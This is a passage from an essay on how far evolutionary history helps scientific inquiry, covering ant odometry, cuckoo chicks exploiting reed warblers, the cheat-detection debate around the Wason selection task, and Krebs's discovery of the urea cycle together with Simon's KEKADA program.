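Ants sometimes carry their nestmates from one nest to another, so the carried ants travel without taking steps. Pfeffer and Wittlinger (2016), in *Optic flow odometry operates independently of stride integration in carried ants*, showed that a carried ant can still measure how far it has travelled, using visual flow alone. It cannot transfer this measurement to its stride integrator, which measures distance from its steps. *Cataglyphis* therefore has two independent ways of measuring distance, although visual flow has only a slight effect when an ant is walking. Wolf, Wittlinger and Pfeffer (2018), in *Two distance memories in desert ants*, wrote that the two apparently evolved independently. They studied how the two interact by covering the lower parts of ants' eyes during different parts of the journey.

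Detailed knowledge of how an animal lives can suggest better hypotheses than a general statement of its problem. Knowing only that a forager has to get home gives no reason to expect it to have two ways of measuring distance, but someone who also knew that ants carry one another might well have guessed that they could not rely on counting steps alone. In this case, though, the connection is easier to see after the experiment than before it.

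Researchers have also begun to find the neurons that could do the adding. In 2017 a team including Thomas Stone, Barbara Webb and Stanley Heinze recorded from bee brains and found that neurons sensitive to the direction of polarised light and neurons sensitive to the speed of visual flow converge in the central complex, a structure in the middle of the insect brain. They used electron microscopy to identify cells that might hold the running total, and built a computer model of a circuit that could use that total to steer home. The model makes the proposed circuit plausible but doesn't establish that those cells store the total. The bee recordings also don't show where an ant's stride signal would enter the circuit.

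### Hospitality or exploitation

We can see that an ant running to its nest is going home without knowing any evolutionary theory. A reed warbler feeding a young cuckoo is much easier to misinterpret. In *Interpretability Creationism*, an essay in The Gradient mainly about neural networks, Naomi Saphra recounts that for centuries Europeans thought a cuckoo's egg honoured the nesting bird by giving it a chance to show Christian hospitality.

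*Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies 1999) describes how a female cuckoo removes one of the warbler's eggs and lays her own in its place in less than ten seconds. Her chick usually hatches first and, still naked and blind, pushes the other eggs out of the nest. The warblers then feed it for about 20 days in the nest and two more weeks after it leaves. It can grow to six times their weight, and they raise none of their own young from that nest.

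Reed warblers attack cuckoos near their nests and often throw out eggs that look unlike their own. These defences would be odd if raising cuckoos benefited the hosts. Birds that are unsuitable as hosts, because they nest in holes or feed their chicks on seeds, rarely reject a strange egg. The best explanation is that egg rejection evolved in response to cuckoos, which makes the hosts victims of exploitation that they have evolved to resist only partly.

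This history corrects a mistake about the function of the feeding, but as with anger, facts about reproductive success do not establish what motivates the behavior. An exploited warbler need not be reluctant, and may feed the cuckoo for the same immediate reasons that it would feed its own young.

The history also doesn't explain why birds that reject strange eggs accept such a strange chick. Perhaps the hosts haven't had time to evolve a defence, or perhaps accepting any chick is the best rule available to them. Arnon Lotem pointed out in 1993 that if a bird learned to recognise its young from its first brood, and that brood was a cuckoo, it would reject its own chicks for the rest of its life. Davies thinks each kind of explanation is likely to hold for some hosts of parasitic birds.

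Lotem's argument fits the reed warbler well, but it would be a poor guide to hosts in general. According to *Tricking Parents* (2021), a review of how parasitic chicks manipulate their hosts, Australian birds called gerygones drag cuckoo chicks out of the nest, sometimes within hours of hatching. Superb fairy-wrens may desert a nest that contains a cuckoo, and their main cue is that there is only one chick. Rebecca Kilner, who studied cuckoos with Davies, later helped to discover that Australian hosts reject cuckoo chicks. In an interview with Sridhar (2017), *Revisiting Kilner et al. 1999*, she called the finding "a complete shock at the time".

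### What keeps the warblers working

Once a host has accepted a cuckoo chick, the chick still needs enough food. Reed warblers bring a single cuckoo about as much food as they would bring four chicks of their own. Biologists had suggested several reasons, including the cuckoo's size and its bright red gape (open mouth). The gape might act as a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated cue that produces a stronger response than the natural one. Each suggestion was compatible with the cuckoo having evolved to exploit its host.

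Davies, Kilner and David Noble tested size first. They replaced each warbler brood with a single blackbird or song thrush chick that weighed as much as a cuckoo chick. The warblers fed it much less than they would have fed a cuckoo chick, and about as much as one of their own.

The cuckoo's call seemed more promising, because it sounds much like a whole nest of hungry warblers. A single warbler chick calls about 0.3 times a second, a brood about 3.6 times, and a cuckoo 5.6 times. Blackbird and thrush chicks call only about once a second. The researchers put a loudspeaker beside warbler nests containing a lone blackbird or thrush chick and played recordings of a cuckoo begging. The warblers now brought the chick as much food as they would have brought a cuckoo, and recordings of a warbler brood had the same effect. To check that the birds were not just responding to extra noise, the researchers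 also played recordings at nests with ordinary warbler broods. The parents brought more food when they heard a cuckoo or a brood, but not when they heard a single warbler chick.

The cuckoo nestling's red gape had less effect on feeding than people had supposed. In *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo*, Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999) reddened the mouths of host nestlings. Robins, dunnocks and reed warblers gave the red-mouthed chicks no more food than their nestmates, and reddening a whole brood of reed warblers did not increase the feeding rate either.

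The area of the gape does matter. Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999), in *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication*, found that warbler parents combine what they see with what they hear, and that the two signals together indicate the chicks' need more accurately than either does alone. Four warbler chicks display four open mouths, but a cuckoo has only one, so it has to make up the difference by calling even faster than a brood. The cuckoo exploits a rule that works well when the parents are feeding their own young.

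Kilner and her colleagues had one equation relating the chicks' need to their begging and another relating begging to the parents' response. The units did not match, so they could not combine the equations into a complete formula for the rule that would predict exactly how much food a given need would bring. Kilner told Sridhar that she still saw no way around the problem.

Evolutionary reasoning about the chick also had mixed success. A cuckoo is unrelated to its hosts, so it loses nothing genetically by exhausting them, and theory predicts that it will be greedier than a warbler chick. In *How selfish is a cuckoo chick?*, Kilner and Davies (1999) found that cuckoos demanded more food than a warbler brood relative to one measure of need but not relative to another. The cuckoos grew about as fast as a brood of four warblers and more slowly than a blackbird chick, so their rapid calling was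 not simply due to an unusual need for food. Davies suggests that a cuckoo might not benefit from demanding more, because the hosts have not evolved to sustain a higher feeding rate.

Other parasitic birds show how little the problem determines the solution. A young Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo also grows up alone, with too few mouths to display. It has bare yellow patches on its wings that look like the gapes of extra chicks, and experiments confirmed that they increase feeding. Exaggerated begging also doesn't work on every host. *Tricking Parents* describes an experiment at the nests of baywings, a South American species, in which the long, tremulous calls of shiny cowbird chicks produced no more feeding than silence, although the same calls had worked on other birds.

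Some cuckoo chicks may partly learn their calls in the nest. In a 2006 study, Madden and Davies moved cuckoo chicks from reed warbler nests to dunnock nests, and the chicks developed calls like those of cuckoos that dunnocks normally raise. Each host species responded more strongly to the calls of cuckoos raised by its own kind. Later recordings showed no consistent differences between the calls of cuckoos raised by several other hosts, so it is uncertain how common this learning is.

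Evolutionary history therefore helped in different ways with the two animals. It gave researchers studying the ant the well-defined problem of how to measure a journey, and several possible solutions to test. The warbler's feeding seemed to have an obvious purpose, which evolutionary history showed was wrong. This correction also changed what was worth investigating, since a researcher who saw the cuckoo as a guest would have had little reason to look for a trick. But Kilner began her work without knowing whether cuckoo chicks used a special trick or the ordinary signals between chicks and parents. Both would have been exploitation, and she needed experiments with a loudspeaker and a blackbird chick to find out which it was.

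## Predicting how people reason from how the human mind evolved

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby hoped to get more out of evolutionary reasoning than the biologists who studied ants and warblers had. They wanted to start from a problem our ancestors faced, in this case cheating, and derive new facts about how people reason. *Adaptations for Reasoning About Social Exchange* (Cosmides and Tooby, 2015) reviews 25 years of this work, which is the best-known attempt to infer a reasoning process from evolution. An earlier chapter, *Cognitive Adaptations for Social Exchange* (Cosmides and Tooby, 1992), opens with a rhetorical question from the biologist George Williams, who asked whether we would understand the mind much better if we knew "the purpose for which it was designed".

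### Four cards

Most of the evidence comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. A participant reads a rule of the form "if P, then Q" and sees four cards. Each card has a fact about P on one side and a fact about Q on the other, and the participant names the cards she must turn over to find out whether any card breaks the rule. In one version, each card stands for a patient, and the rule is a doctor's belief that everyone with Ebbinghaus disease is forgetful. In another, each card stands for a teenager, and the rule is the parents' condition that teenagers who borrow the car must fill the tank.

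| Card | Disease rule | Car rule |
|---|---|---|
| P | has the disease | borrowed the car |
| not-P | does not have the disease | did not borrow the car |
| Q | is forgetful | filled the tank |
| not-Q | is not forgetful | did not fill the tank |

Only P together with not-Q can break either rule. The participant should therefore turn over the P card, which might have not-Q on the back, and the not-Q card, which might have P on the back. Turning over the Q card doesn't help, because a forgetful patient fits the doctor's rule whether or not he has the disease. Most people who try the disease problem choose P alone, or P and Q. Of 111 college students, 26 per cent got it right, whereas 76 per cent of students solved the car problem. Usually 5 to 30 per cent of people succeed with descriptive rules, and 65 to 80 per cent with rules like the one about the car. Even a semester of logic doesn't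 improve people's performance on descriptive rules.

The two problems have the same logical form, so someone who solved them by formal logic alone would find them equally easy. In the 1980s psychologists usually attributed the difference in difficulty to familiarity. Most people can remember somebody returning a car with an empty tank, and on this view the memory helps them choose the right cards.

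### From cheats to a cheat detector

Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, proposed a different explanation. The argument that she and Tooby developed has five steps:

1. People have traded goods and favours for a very long time. Exchange occurs in every documented culture and is probably at least as old as the genus *Homo*.
2. Exchange between non-relatives can persist only if those who give can stop giving to cheats, who take a benefit without meeting the condition attached to it.
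3. Selection therefore favoured people who could detect cheats.
4. For an important problem that keeps recurring, selection tends to build a specialised mechanism.
5. People today should therefore be good at finding those who break a social contract (a rule that makes a benefit conditional on meeting a requirement), even if they are bad at finding violations of other rules.

The second step comes from game theory. Suppose that two partners have ten chances to do each other a favour, and that each favour costs the giver 1 unit of reproductive success and is worth 3 to the receiver. Two partners who always help gain 10 × (3 − 1) = 20 units each. A cheat whose partner always helps gains 30, and the partner loses 10, so cheats will spread in a population of unconditional helpers. But if the partner stops after the first favour that goes unreturned, the cheat gains only 3. Two of these conditional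 helpers still gain 20 each. In general, with n rounds, a benefit b and a cost c, conditional helpers do better with each other than a cheat does with them whenever

n × (b − c) > b

To help conditionally, an animal must be able to tell who has cheated, but the calculation doesn't specify how. An animal with a good memory and a general ability to reason about rules might satisfy the same selection criterion, so the argument depends heavily on the fourth step. Cosmides defends this step by arguing that success means different things for different kinds of problems, so an animal that had to learn about exchange by trial and error would make too many harmful mistakes. Nettle and Scott-Phillips (2023), in *Is a non-evolutionary psychology possible?*, call the step a gambit. It assumes that the mind has a separate set of mechanisms for each problem that evolutionary biologists happened to model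 separately, but selection need not have divided the mind that way. Still, the gambit led to unusually definite predictions.

### Tattoos and cassava root

If people have a mechanism for reasoning about exchange, they should do well even with a rule from a culture they have never heard of. Cosmides invented such rules, including one that a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. In one story, cassava was a rationed benefit, and only men with tattoos were entitled to it. In another, the same rule was merely an observation, and the story suggested that men with and without tattoos lived in different places and ate whatever was available.

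In each of four experiments, 24 Harvard undergraduates solved four problems: an unfamiliar social contract, an unfamiliar descriptive rule, a familiar descriptive rule about what transport people take to each city, and an abstract rule about letters and numbers. The social contract was a law in Experiments 1 and 3 and a private bargain in Experiments 2 and 4.

Experiments 3 and 4 also switched the two halves of the unfamiliar rules. The cassava rule became "if a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root". A cheat is still someone who eats cassava without a tattoo, but eating cassava is now Q and having no tattoo is not-P. Someone looking for cheats should therefore choose not-P and Q. That answer is wrong in formal logic, and people almost never give it. The logical answer is still P and not-Q, but those cards stand for a man who has met the requirement and a man who has not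 taken the benefit, and neither can be a cheat.

| Type of rule | Chose P and not-Q (Experiments 1 and 2) | Chose not-P and Q (Experiments 3 and 4, unfamiliar rules switched) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar social contract | 75% and 71% | 67% and 75% |
| Unfamiliar description | 21% and 25% | 4% and 0% |
| Familiar description | 46% and 38% | 0% and 0% |
| Letters and numbers | 25% and 29% | 0% and 0% |

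Only one of the 48 students in the last two experiments gave the logical answer to the switched social contract. Familiarity cannot explain these results, since the students knew far more about city transport than about cassava and tattoos. The results also cannot be due to social content prompting people to apply formal logic to the words of the rule.

Gerd Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug found in 1992 that the answer also depends on whose side the participant takes, even when the rule and the cards are the same. Suppose a firm's rule is that an employee who gets a pension must have worked there for over ten years. People in the employer's role check those who have pensions and those who have worked for less than ten years (P and not-Q). People in the employee's role check those who have no pension and those who have worked for more than ten years (not-P and Q), because those are the people the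 firm might have cheated.

These results are impressive, but it is less clear which stage of thinking produced them. The story had made clear that only tattooed men were entitled to cassava. A student who took the switched rule to mean this, and then looked for violations in the ordinary way, would also choose the cassava eater and the man without a tattoo. Cosmides and Tooby reply that formal logic does not allow anyone to turn "if tattoo, then cassava" into "if cassava, then tattoo", and that people make this inference because they have rules of inference specific to exchange. But then the special mechanism may affect how people understand the rule rather than how they search for violations, and critics have offered other accounts of how people understand rules.

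### Explanations without a history of cheating

In 1985, Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed that people learn a general schema for permission from everyday life, where they must often meet a condition before doing something. In one of their experiments, the rule was that anyone who takes "action A" must first satisfy "precondition P". The rule did not include a benefit, yet 61 per cent of participants answered correctly, compared with 19 per cent for a rule about letters and numbers. Cosmides objected that participants might have done better on the permission problem because it gave more context and restated its rule in other words.

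If Cheng and Holyoak are right, people should do well with permission rules of every kind. Cosmides and Tooby tested this with a law requiring adolescents to tie a piece of red volcanic rock around their ankle. When the law applied to going out at night, 80 per cent of participants answered correctly, compared with 44 per cent when it applied to taking out the garbage. In another experiment, they kept the social contract the same and changed the motive of the person who might have broken it. If she had a reason to cheat, 68 per cent chose the right cards, but only 27 per cent did if she meant well and was merely inattentive. They had predicted this drop from their theory, because the point of detecting cheats is to learn whom to avoid, and an honest mistake reveals little about that.

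People are also good at detecting violations of safety rules, such as the rule that people must wear a gas mask when working with toxic gases. Laurence Fiddick found that people detect accidental violations of these rules as well as deliberate ones. Cosmides and Tooby take this to mean that people have a second mechanism, for noticing who is in danger, since someone who forgets a gas mask is in as much danger as someone who refuses to wear one. The learned permission schema, as Cheng and Holyoak described it, predicts none of these differences.

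Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto published a rival account in 1995 that is harder to dismiss. They argue that the selection task mainly shows how people understand the rule. People interpret the rule as they would any other remark, then choose the cards that seem relevant to that interpretation. Information is more relevant if it changes more of what someone believes or can conclude, and if it takes less effort to process. People who hear that everyone with a certain disease is forgetful tend to think of forgetful patients, so they choose P and Q. People who hear that borrowers must fill the tank think of a borrower who didn't, because that is the case that matters.

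A purely descriptive rule should therefore become easy if people can readily imagine the P-and-not-Q case and have a reason to care about it. Sperber, Cara and Girotto designed problems to test this. One involved a rumour that virgins in a religious group had had children by artificial insemination, and the reply that if a woman in the group had a child, she had had sex. A large majority chose the right cards, those for the woman with a child and the woman who had never had sex, although the rule has nothing to do with exchange. More than half also solved the most favourable version of a problem about letters and numbers printed by a machine.

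These experiments don't rule out a cheat detector, since people could have one and still be good at other things. But they weaken the argument for it, because a general process that makes virgin mothers easy to think of could do the same for cheats. Cosmides and Tooby list relevance theory among the alternatives they have eliminated, partly because people detect cheating better than honest mistakes. A relevance theorist could answer that a likely cheat is more relevant to most people than someone who is absent-minded. This explanation is plausible, but it is easier to give once the result is known.

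In *Does the selection task detect cheater-detection?*, Sperber and Girotto make a more basic criticism. They contend that researchers have not yet tested the hypothesis of a cheat detector, because they have relied almost entirely on the selection task. Sperber and Girotto still expect evolutionary psychology to succeed to the extent that it leads psychologists to rethink human cognition in evolutionary terms.

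The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 2000 that the supposed effect of cheating comes from comparing two different tasks. Participants have to reason about whether the doctor's claim about Ebbinghaus disease is true, whereas they only have to reason from the parents' rule about the car, which is in force whatever the teenagers do. A borrower has to fill the tank, so anyone with an empty tank had better not have borrowed the car, and participants are unlikely to overlook the card showing an empty tank (not-Q). Atran, in *A cheater-detection module?*, likewise contrasts descriptive rules, which people usually get wrong, with rules about what someone must do, which they get right.

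Cosmides and Tooby reply that participants did badly on both the garbage rule and the rule with the inattentive violator, even though both were rules about what people must do and both were in force. Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010), in *Adaptive Specializations, Social Exchange, and the Evolution of Human Intelligence*, conclude from such tests that rules of obligation as a class do not make people look for violations. This is a good reply to the claim that obligation explains the whole effect, but 44 per cent for the garbage rule is well above the usual range for descriptive rules, so obligation might explain part of it. The 27 per cent for honest mistakes is within that range and fits Fodor's explanation less well.

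### A patient who could spot danger but not cheats

If one mechanism handled both social contracts and safety rules, damage to it should impair reasoning about both. Valerie Stone and her colleagues tested this in 2002 with a patient, R.M., who had damage on both sides of the brain to the orbitofrontal cortex (behind the forehead, above the eyes) and the front of the temporal lobes. The damage had disconnected both amygdalae. The researchers first made sure that the two kinds of problem were equally hard for people without brain damage, who got 70 per cent of the social contracts and 71 per cent of the safety rules right. The average difference between a person's two scores was 1.2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 11.5.

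R.M. got 70 per cent of the safety rules right but only 39 per cent of the social contracts. This 31-point gap is about 2.6 standard deviations larger than the average gap. He could evidently understand an "if … then" rule and search for violations of it, so anyone who explains the task by a single general process has to explain why he did so much worse on social contracts.

R.M. is only one person, however. His result shows that the two kinds of reasoning depend on partly different brain tissue in an adult, but not that natural selection built a mechanism for either. Social contracts may require more understanding of what other people want and intend, and he might have lost some of that ability without losing a mechanism for detecting cheats. Learning can also produce specialised skills. Brain damage can destroy a person's ability to read while leaving speech intact, yet writing is too recent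 for natural selection to have built a mechanism for reading. Nettle and Scott-Phillips use reading as their example of an ability that people acquire through practice by drawing on older ones, such as language and recognising objects by sight.

Cosmides and Tooby argue that people don't learn to detect cheats in this way. Children can do it by the age of three or four, and the Shiwiar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon, do it as reliably as adults in market economies. People are also as good with strange social contracts as with familiar ones, though we would expect practice to make them better with the familiar ones. These facts count against simple theories of learning. They are weaker evidence against the theory that people learn the general idea of a fair exchange very early, because children everywhere take part in exchanges and complain about unfair ones.

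The two sides have not agreed. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology states on its research page, *Reasoning about Social Exchange*, that the results rule out "every alternative hypothesis we know of". Nettle and Scott-Phillips still treated the explanations as competitors in 2023. The experiments show convincingly that benefits, intentions and points of view affect how people choose cards. It is uncertain whether these effects come from a mechanism that evolved to catch cheats or from a more general way of understanding what others say and want.

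### Ancestors nobody can test

Even if the detector exists, it is only one success for the method of inferring a present mechanism from a past problem. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin doubted that anyone could know enough about the past to use the method. In a 1998 essay on the evolution of cognition, he argued that explaining a mental trait by selection requires evidence that ancestors differed in the trait, that they inherited these differences, and that the differences affected how many children they had. Fossils and stone tools preserve almost none of this evidence.

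The philosopher David Buller raises a related dilemma in Scientific American's *Evolution of the Mind*. If psychologists describe an ancestral problem in general terms, such as attracting a mate, they can be sure it existed but can infer little about how humans solved it. Male bowerbirds attract mates by decorating bowers, for example, while male hangingflies offer captured prey. If psychologists describe the problem precisely enough to suggest a particular mechanism, they are mostly guessing about how early humans lived.

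Buller adds Lewontin's argument that the problems a species faces depend on what the species is already like. A woodpecker and a thrush may live around the same tree, but the bark matters only to the woodpecker, and the stones on the ground matter only to the thrush, which uses them to break snail shells. Researchers would therefore need to know something about the minds human ancestors already had to know which features of the ancient social world shaped the human mind. They would also need that knowledge to work out how selection solved a problem, because selection modifies existing traits. Thompson and Layzell could load an ancestor of their circuit into a chip and experiment on it, but psychologists can't run experiments such as the selection task on extinct human ancestors like *Homo erectus*.

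Social exchange is one of the better cases for Cosmides and Tooby's approach. The game theory applies to any creatures that exchange favours repeatedly and can refuse to continue, so it does not depend on a detailed picture of life in the Pleistocene. But because it is so general, it supports only the claim that our ancestors had to detect cheats somehow. They could have done this with learned schemas or general reasoning rather than a specialised mechanism.

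The philosopher Subrena Smith raises what she calls the matching problem in *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?* (2020). She argues that to explain a present mental mechanism by its evolutionary history, psychologists must show that it corresponds to a mechanism that selection favoured in the ancestral environment, that it descends from that mechanism, and that it has kept the same function. She thinks that evolutionary psychologists cannot show this, and that their explanations therefore fail. Maung's *The matching problem for evolutionary psychiatry* extends the objection to evolutionary explanations of mental disorders.

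The selection task can at most show how the cheat detector works today. It can't show that people 200,000 years ago had the same mechanism, or rule out that they detected cheats with a broader ability that later became specialised. A pattern found in all modern humans is some evidence of common descent, but several histories could have produced it.

ProSocial World's *Is Evolutionary Psychology Impossible* replies to Smith that a hypothesis about the past might be true even if nobody could test it. Smith seems to prefer the view that evolution gave us a general or only modestly specialised learning system, but she cannot support that view merely by showing that its rival is untestable. This is correct, but it shows only that the cheat detector's proposed evolutionary history could be true, and gives no reason to believe it.

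Nettle and Scott-Phillips reply more broadly that nearly all psychology depends on evolution, whether or not psychologists mention it. Psychologists constantly speak of what mental processes are for, as when they say that vision serves to recognise objects. They argue that such talk makes sense only because natural selection produces parts that do something useful for the organism. They also object that Smith takes evolutionary psychologists to be explaining present behaviour rather than the mechanisms behind it. This objection doesn't solve the matching problem, which Smith states in terms of mechanisms. Their main point does show that psychologists can't avoid evolutionary assumptions simply by rejecting Cosmides and Tooby. But the assumption that mental mechanisms have evolved functions is much weaker than the claim that one of them evolved to detect cheats.

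### Where a hypothesis comes from and what supports it

Cosmides and Tooby use evolution both to think of hypotheses and to support them, and the objections apply mainly to the second use. Evolution worked well as a source of hypotheses. Psychologists had used the selection task for two decades before Cosmides tried switching a social contract, and a researcher who thought only about familiarity would have had no reason to try that. The switched-rule results would hold even if Lewontin and Smith were right about everything.

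How far a result supports a hypothesis depends on how probable the result would be if the hypothesis were true, compared with how probable it would be if a rival were true:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(result if the rival is true)

If familiarity governed people's choices, hardly anyone would choose not-P and Q for the switched social contract, but 16 of 24 students did in one experiment and 18 of 24 in the other. This is very strong evidence against familiarity. It does little to favour the detector over ordinary reasoning, because people who understood from the story that only tattooed men may eat cassava would be likely to make the same choice by reasoning in an ordinary way. These comparisons don't depend on where Cosmides got the idea.

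Predicting a result has some value because the researcher can't then adjust the hypothesis to fit it. Cosmides can claim this credit for the switched rules, but less of it for the ordinary social contracts, since all 16 earlier experiments with such rules had found a substantial effect.

Evolutionary history can also change how likely an explanation is before we see the experimental result. It raises the probability that people can detect cheats by some means, but it favours a specialised detector over a general process only for someone who already accepts that selection usually builds specialised mechanisms. According to Nettle and Scott-Phillips, both sides of the dispute over the selection task accept that mental mechanisms are adaptations with specialised functions, but disagree about which processes produce the results. Their shared view of evolution therefore cannot settle which processes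 are responsible.

Evolutionary reasoning is even less useful for understanding how people solve problems that their ancestors never met. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, Cosmides and Tooby distinguish dedicated intelligence, which solves a fixed set of problems, from improvisational intelligence, which devises solutions to new ones. They think people have both, and suggest that improvisation may have come from combining many specialised abilities. But they call it a profound puzzle how improvisational intelligence could have evolved at all, and people need this kind of intelligence to investigate something nobody has understood before.

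## How Hans Krebs found the urea cycle, and whether inquiry is itself a kind of evolution

People have exchanged favours since long before recorded history, so natural selection at least had time to affect how they reason about cheats. Biochemistry is only about two centuries old, which is too recent for selection to have shaped how people reason about it. In 1931 and 1932 the German doctor Hans Krebs and his student Kurt Henseleit worked out how the liver makes urea, the compound in which mammals get rid of surplus nitrogen. None of their ancestors had survived or had more children because they were good at solving that kind of problem.

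Evolution could help to explain how Krebs found the urea cycle, because he may have used abilities that evolved for other purposes. Some psychologists and philosophers suggest, more boldly, that thought itself works as evolution does, by producing variations and keeping the few that succeed. Historians know enough about how Krebs worked to test this claim on his research.

### Abilities that evolved for something else

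The philosopher David Papineau, in *The Evolution of Knowledge*, tries to explain how creatures with our biological history became good at forming accurate beliefs on almost any subject. His puzzle is that most people do badly on simple problems. Suppose that 1 per cent of people like you have a certain cancer, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 10 per cent of healthy people. Your result is positive. Out of 1,000 such people, the 10 with cancer test positive, but so do 99 of the 990 healthy people, so your chance of having it is 10 in 109, or about 9 per cent. Most people get this wrong, and Papineau asks how, if we're so dumb, we sent a man to the moon.

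His answer is that people can notice their guesses going wrong and deliberately adopt a better method, such as doing the sum. He thinks this takes only two abilities, both of which we have other reasons to think our ancestors had. One is an understanding of other minds. By about age four, children who hear that Sally's mother moved Sally's sweets while Sally was out can say that Sally will look in the old place. They therefore understand that a belief can be false, and can want to avoid having a false belief themselves.

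The other ability is means-end reasoning, which Papineau defines as combining separate pieces of general knowledge to choose an action. An animal might have one habit of shaking trees to get fruit and another of throwing things at bears to drive them off. Unless it can combine the two, it will never think of shaking a tree to get something to throw at a bear. A creature that can combine knowledge in this way, and that wants to know the truth about something, can work out how to find it. On this view, our capacity for inquiry is a by-product, which evolutionary biologists call a spandrel.

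The older, quicker ways of judging continue alongside the deliberate ones. Papineau compares them to a visual illusion in which two lines still look unequal after you have measured them and found them equal. He also notes that most people don't invent the methods they use. Once somebody has devised long division or double-entry bookkeeping, schools can teach it to people who never understand why it works. So culture and schooling also help produce a mind, after evolution has shaped it.

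Papineau admits that this leaves a gap, because a creature can have the concept of truth without wanting the truth. He suggests that once some groups began to value true beliefs, selection might have favoured genes that made children quicker to pick up the habit. As evidence, he mentions that people investigate the origin of the universe, which has no obvious practical use, but he concedes that culture alone might explain this.

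His main account is plausible, and it means we don't have to suppose that selection prepared us for science. But it explains very little about how a particular scientist investigates. Krebs shared his evolved abilities with everyone who had failed to solve the urea problem, and with people who lived before chemistry existed. To find out what made Krebs's work different, we have to look at his history and what he did in the laboratory.

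### Slices of liver

The historian Frederic Holmes reconstructed the discovery from Krebs's detailed notebooks, Henseleit's notes, and interviews with Krebs. The encyclopedia entry *Krebs, Hans Adolf* gives the main steps.

As a medical student, Krebs had heard the biochemist Franz Knoop lecture on how little anyone knew about the reactions that turn food into waste products. Knoop thought biochemists should try to establish every reaction in the series. From 1926 Krebs worked in Berlin for Otto Warburg, who kept thin slices of living tissue in a solution and measured their respiration with a manometer, which registers changes in gas pressure. Warburg used the technique to compare cancerous tissue with normal tissue. Krebs thought it could also trace Knoop's missing reactions, but Warburg said he had no interest in such experiments and no room for them in his laboratory. Krebs could not try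 them until 1931, when he was working at a hospital in Freiburg.

By then, biochemists had been studying urea for 60 years. They had fed substances to animals and pumped fluids through isolated organs, and had established that the liver makes urea from amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) and from ammonia. They did not know whether all amino acids were converted by the same route, or whether their nitrogen always became ammonia before it became urea.

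Krebs began in July 1931 by adapting an existing chemical test for urea to Warburg's manometer, so that he could quickly and accurately measure the tiny amounts a slice of liver produces. Henseleit, who needed a topic for his medical thesis, soon took over most of the daily experiments. From August to October, they only confirmed what others had already found. In November they tried adding various amino acids and some products of carbohydrate metabolism, to see whether any changed the rate at which urea formed. In one of these experiments they included an uncommon amino acid called ornithine, "almost as an afterthought". Together with ammonia, it raised the rate dramatically, far more than anything else they had tried.

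They spent the next weeks on controls. By February 1932 they had tested chemical relatives of ornithine and established that these did not have the same effect. They also had to find out whether ornithine was supplying the nitrogen in the extra urea or only helping the liver to make urea from ammonia. Ornithine and urea both contain two nitrogen atoms per molecule, so each molecule of ornithine could supply the nitrogen for at most one molecule of urea. If adding 1 unit of ornithine produces 10 extra units of urea, the nitrogen for at least 9 of them must have come from elsewhere. Krebs found that very small amounts of ornithine were enough, which meant that it was acting as a catalyst, taking part in the process without being used up.

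Biochemists already knew that an enzyme in the liver splits another amino acid, arginine, into ornithine and urea. Krebs was sure that this reaction was connected to his result, but for some time he could not see how, because ornithine is a product of the reaction, and adding more of a product does not normally speed up a reaction.

In late March or early April he saw the answer. If the liver could turn ornithine back into arginine by some other route, using ammonia and carbon dioxide, then arginine would split again, release urea and restore the ornithine. On paper, he wrote down the simplest route that balanced:

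ornithine + 2 ammonia + carbon dioxide → arginine + 2 water

Everything fitted together so well that Krebs believed the answer could not be wrong, and he quickly sent off a short paper. He also recognised that the equation could not be the whole story, since it required four molecules to react at the same moment, which is chemically implausible. Before the paper appeared, he had identified an intermediate, citrulline. The cycle then had three steps:

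1. ornithine + ammonia + carbon dioxide → citrulline + water
2. citrulline + ammonia → arginine + water
3. arginine + water → ornithine + urea

Adding these reactions together cancels everything that appears on both sides and leaves 2 ammonia + carbon dioxide → urea + water. Later biochemists found more intermediates and showed that the second nitrogen atom arrives through aspartic acid, not directly from ammonia, but the cycle is still in the textbooks.

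Accounts written afterwards tend to make the reasoning look shorter than it was. In a thesis on urea synthesis, Paigen (1951) wrote that Krebs and Henseleit proposed their scheme by putting together the effect of ornithine and the fact that the arginine-splitting enzyme is present only in the livers of animals that excrete mainly urea. This summarizes the logic fairly, but Krebs needed four months or more after the ornithine experiment to see how the enzyme fitted in, even though biochemists knew about it from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* notes that philosophers use "discovery" both for the moment of insight and for the whole successful inquiry. Krebs had his insight that spring, in an inquiry that had begun the previous July.

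For years, Krebs had planned to use tissue slices for this kind of problem, and he and Henseleit designed the controls deliberately. He took the slice technique and the manometer from Warburg, the urea test from the American chemist Donald Van Slyke, and his general aim from Knoop. He was lucky with ornithine, but he would have missed its effect if he had not learned from three months of uneventful experiments what rate of urea production to expect. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon makes the general point in *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?*, writing "No surprise without expectations, and no expectations without knowledge."

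A person's recent history is therefore a much better guide to how he will investigate than the history of his species. Someone who knew about Krebs's years with Warburg could have predicted that he would slice tissue and measure gases, and pick a problem in metabolism once he was free to choose, but neither that person nor Krebs could have predicted the ornithine cycle.

### A program that pursues surprises

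Simon thought that scientists make discoveries by the same mental processes that people use to solve other problems, and that one could show this by writing the processes down as a computer program. With Deepak Kulkarni he wrote KEKADA, whose rules they extracted from records of how scientists had worked, above all Holmes's study of Krebs. Kulkarni and Simon (1990), in *Experimentation in Machine Discovery*, describe how it works:

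1. The program receives an experimental result that lies outside the expected range. It might have expected a liver slice with ornithine to produce urea at a rate of 2 to 10 units, for example, and the rate was 20.
2. Its rules generate several hypotheses that might explain the result, and rank them.
3. For the hypothesis it has chosen, other rules propose experiments and set an expected result for each.
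4. A person types in what happened.
5. If the result is within the expected range, the program adjusts its confidence in the hypothesis and continues. If not, it drops what it was doing and starts again from step 1 with the new surprise.

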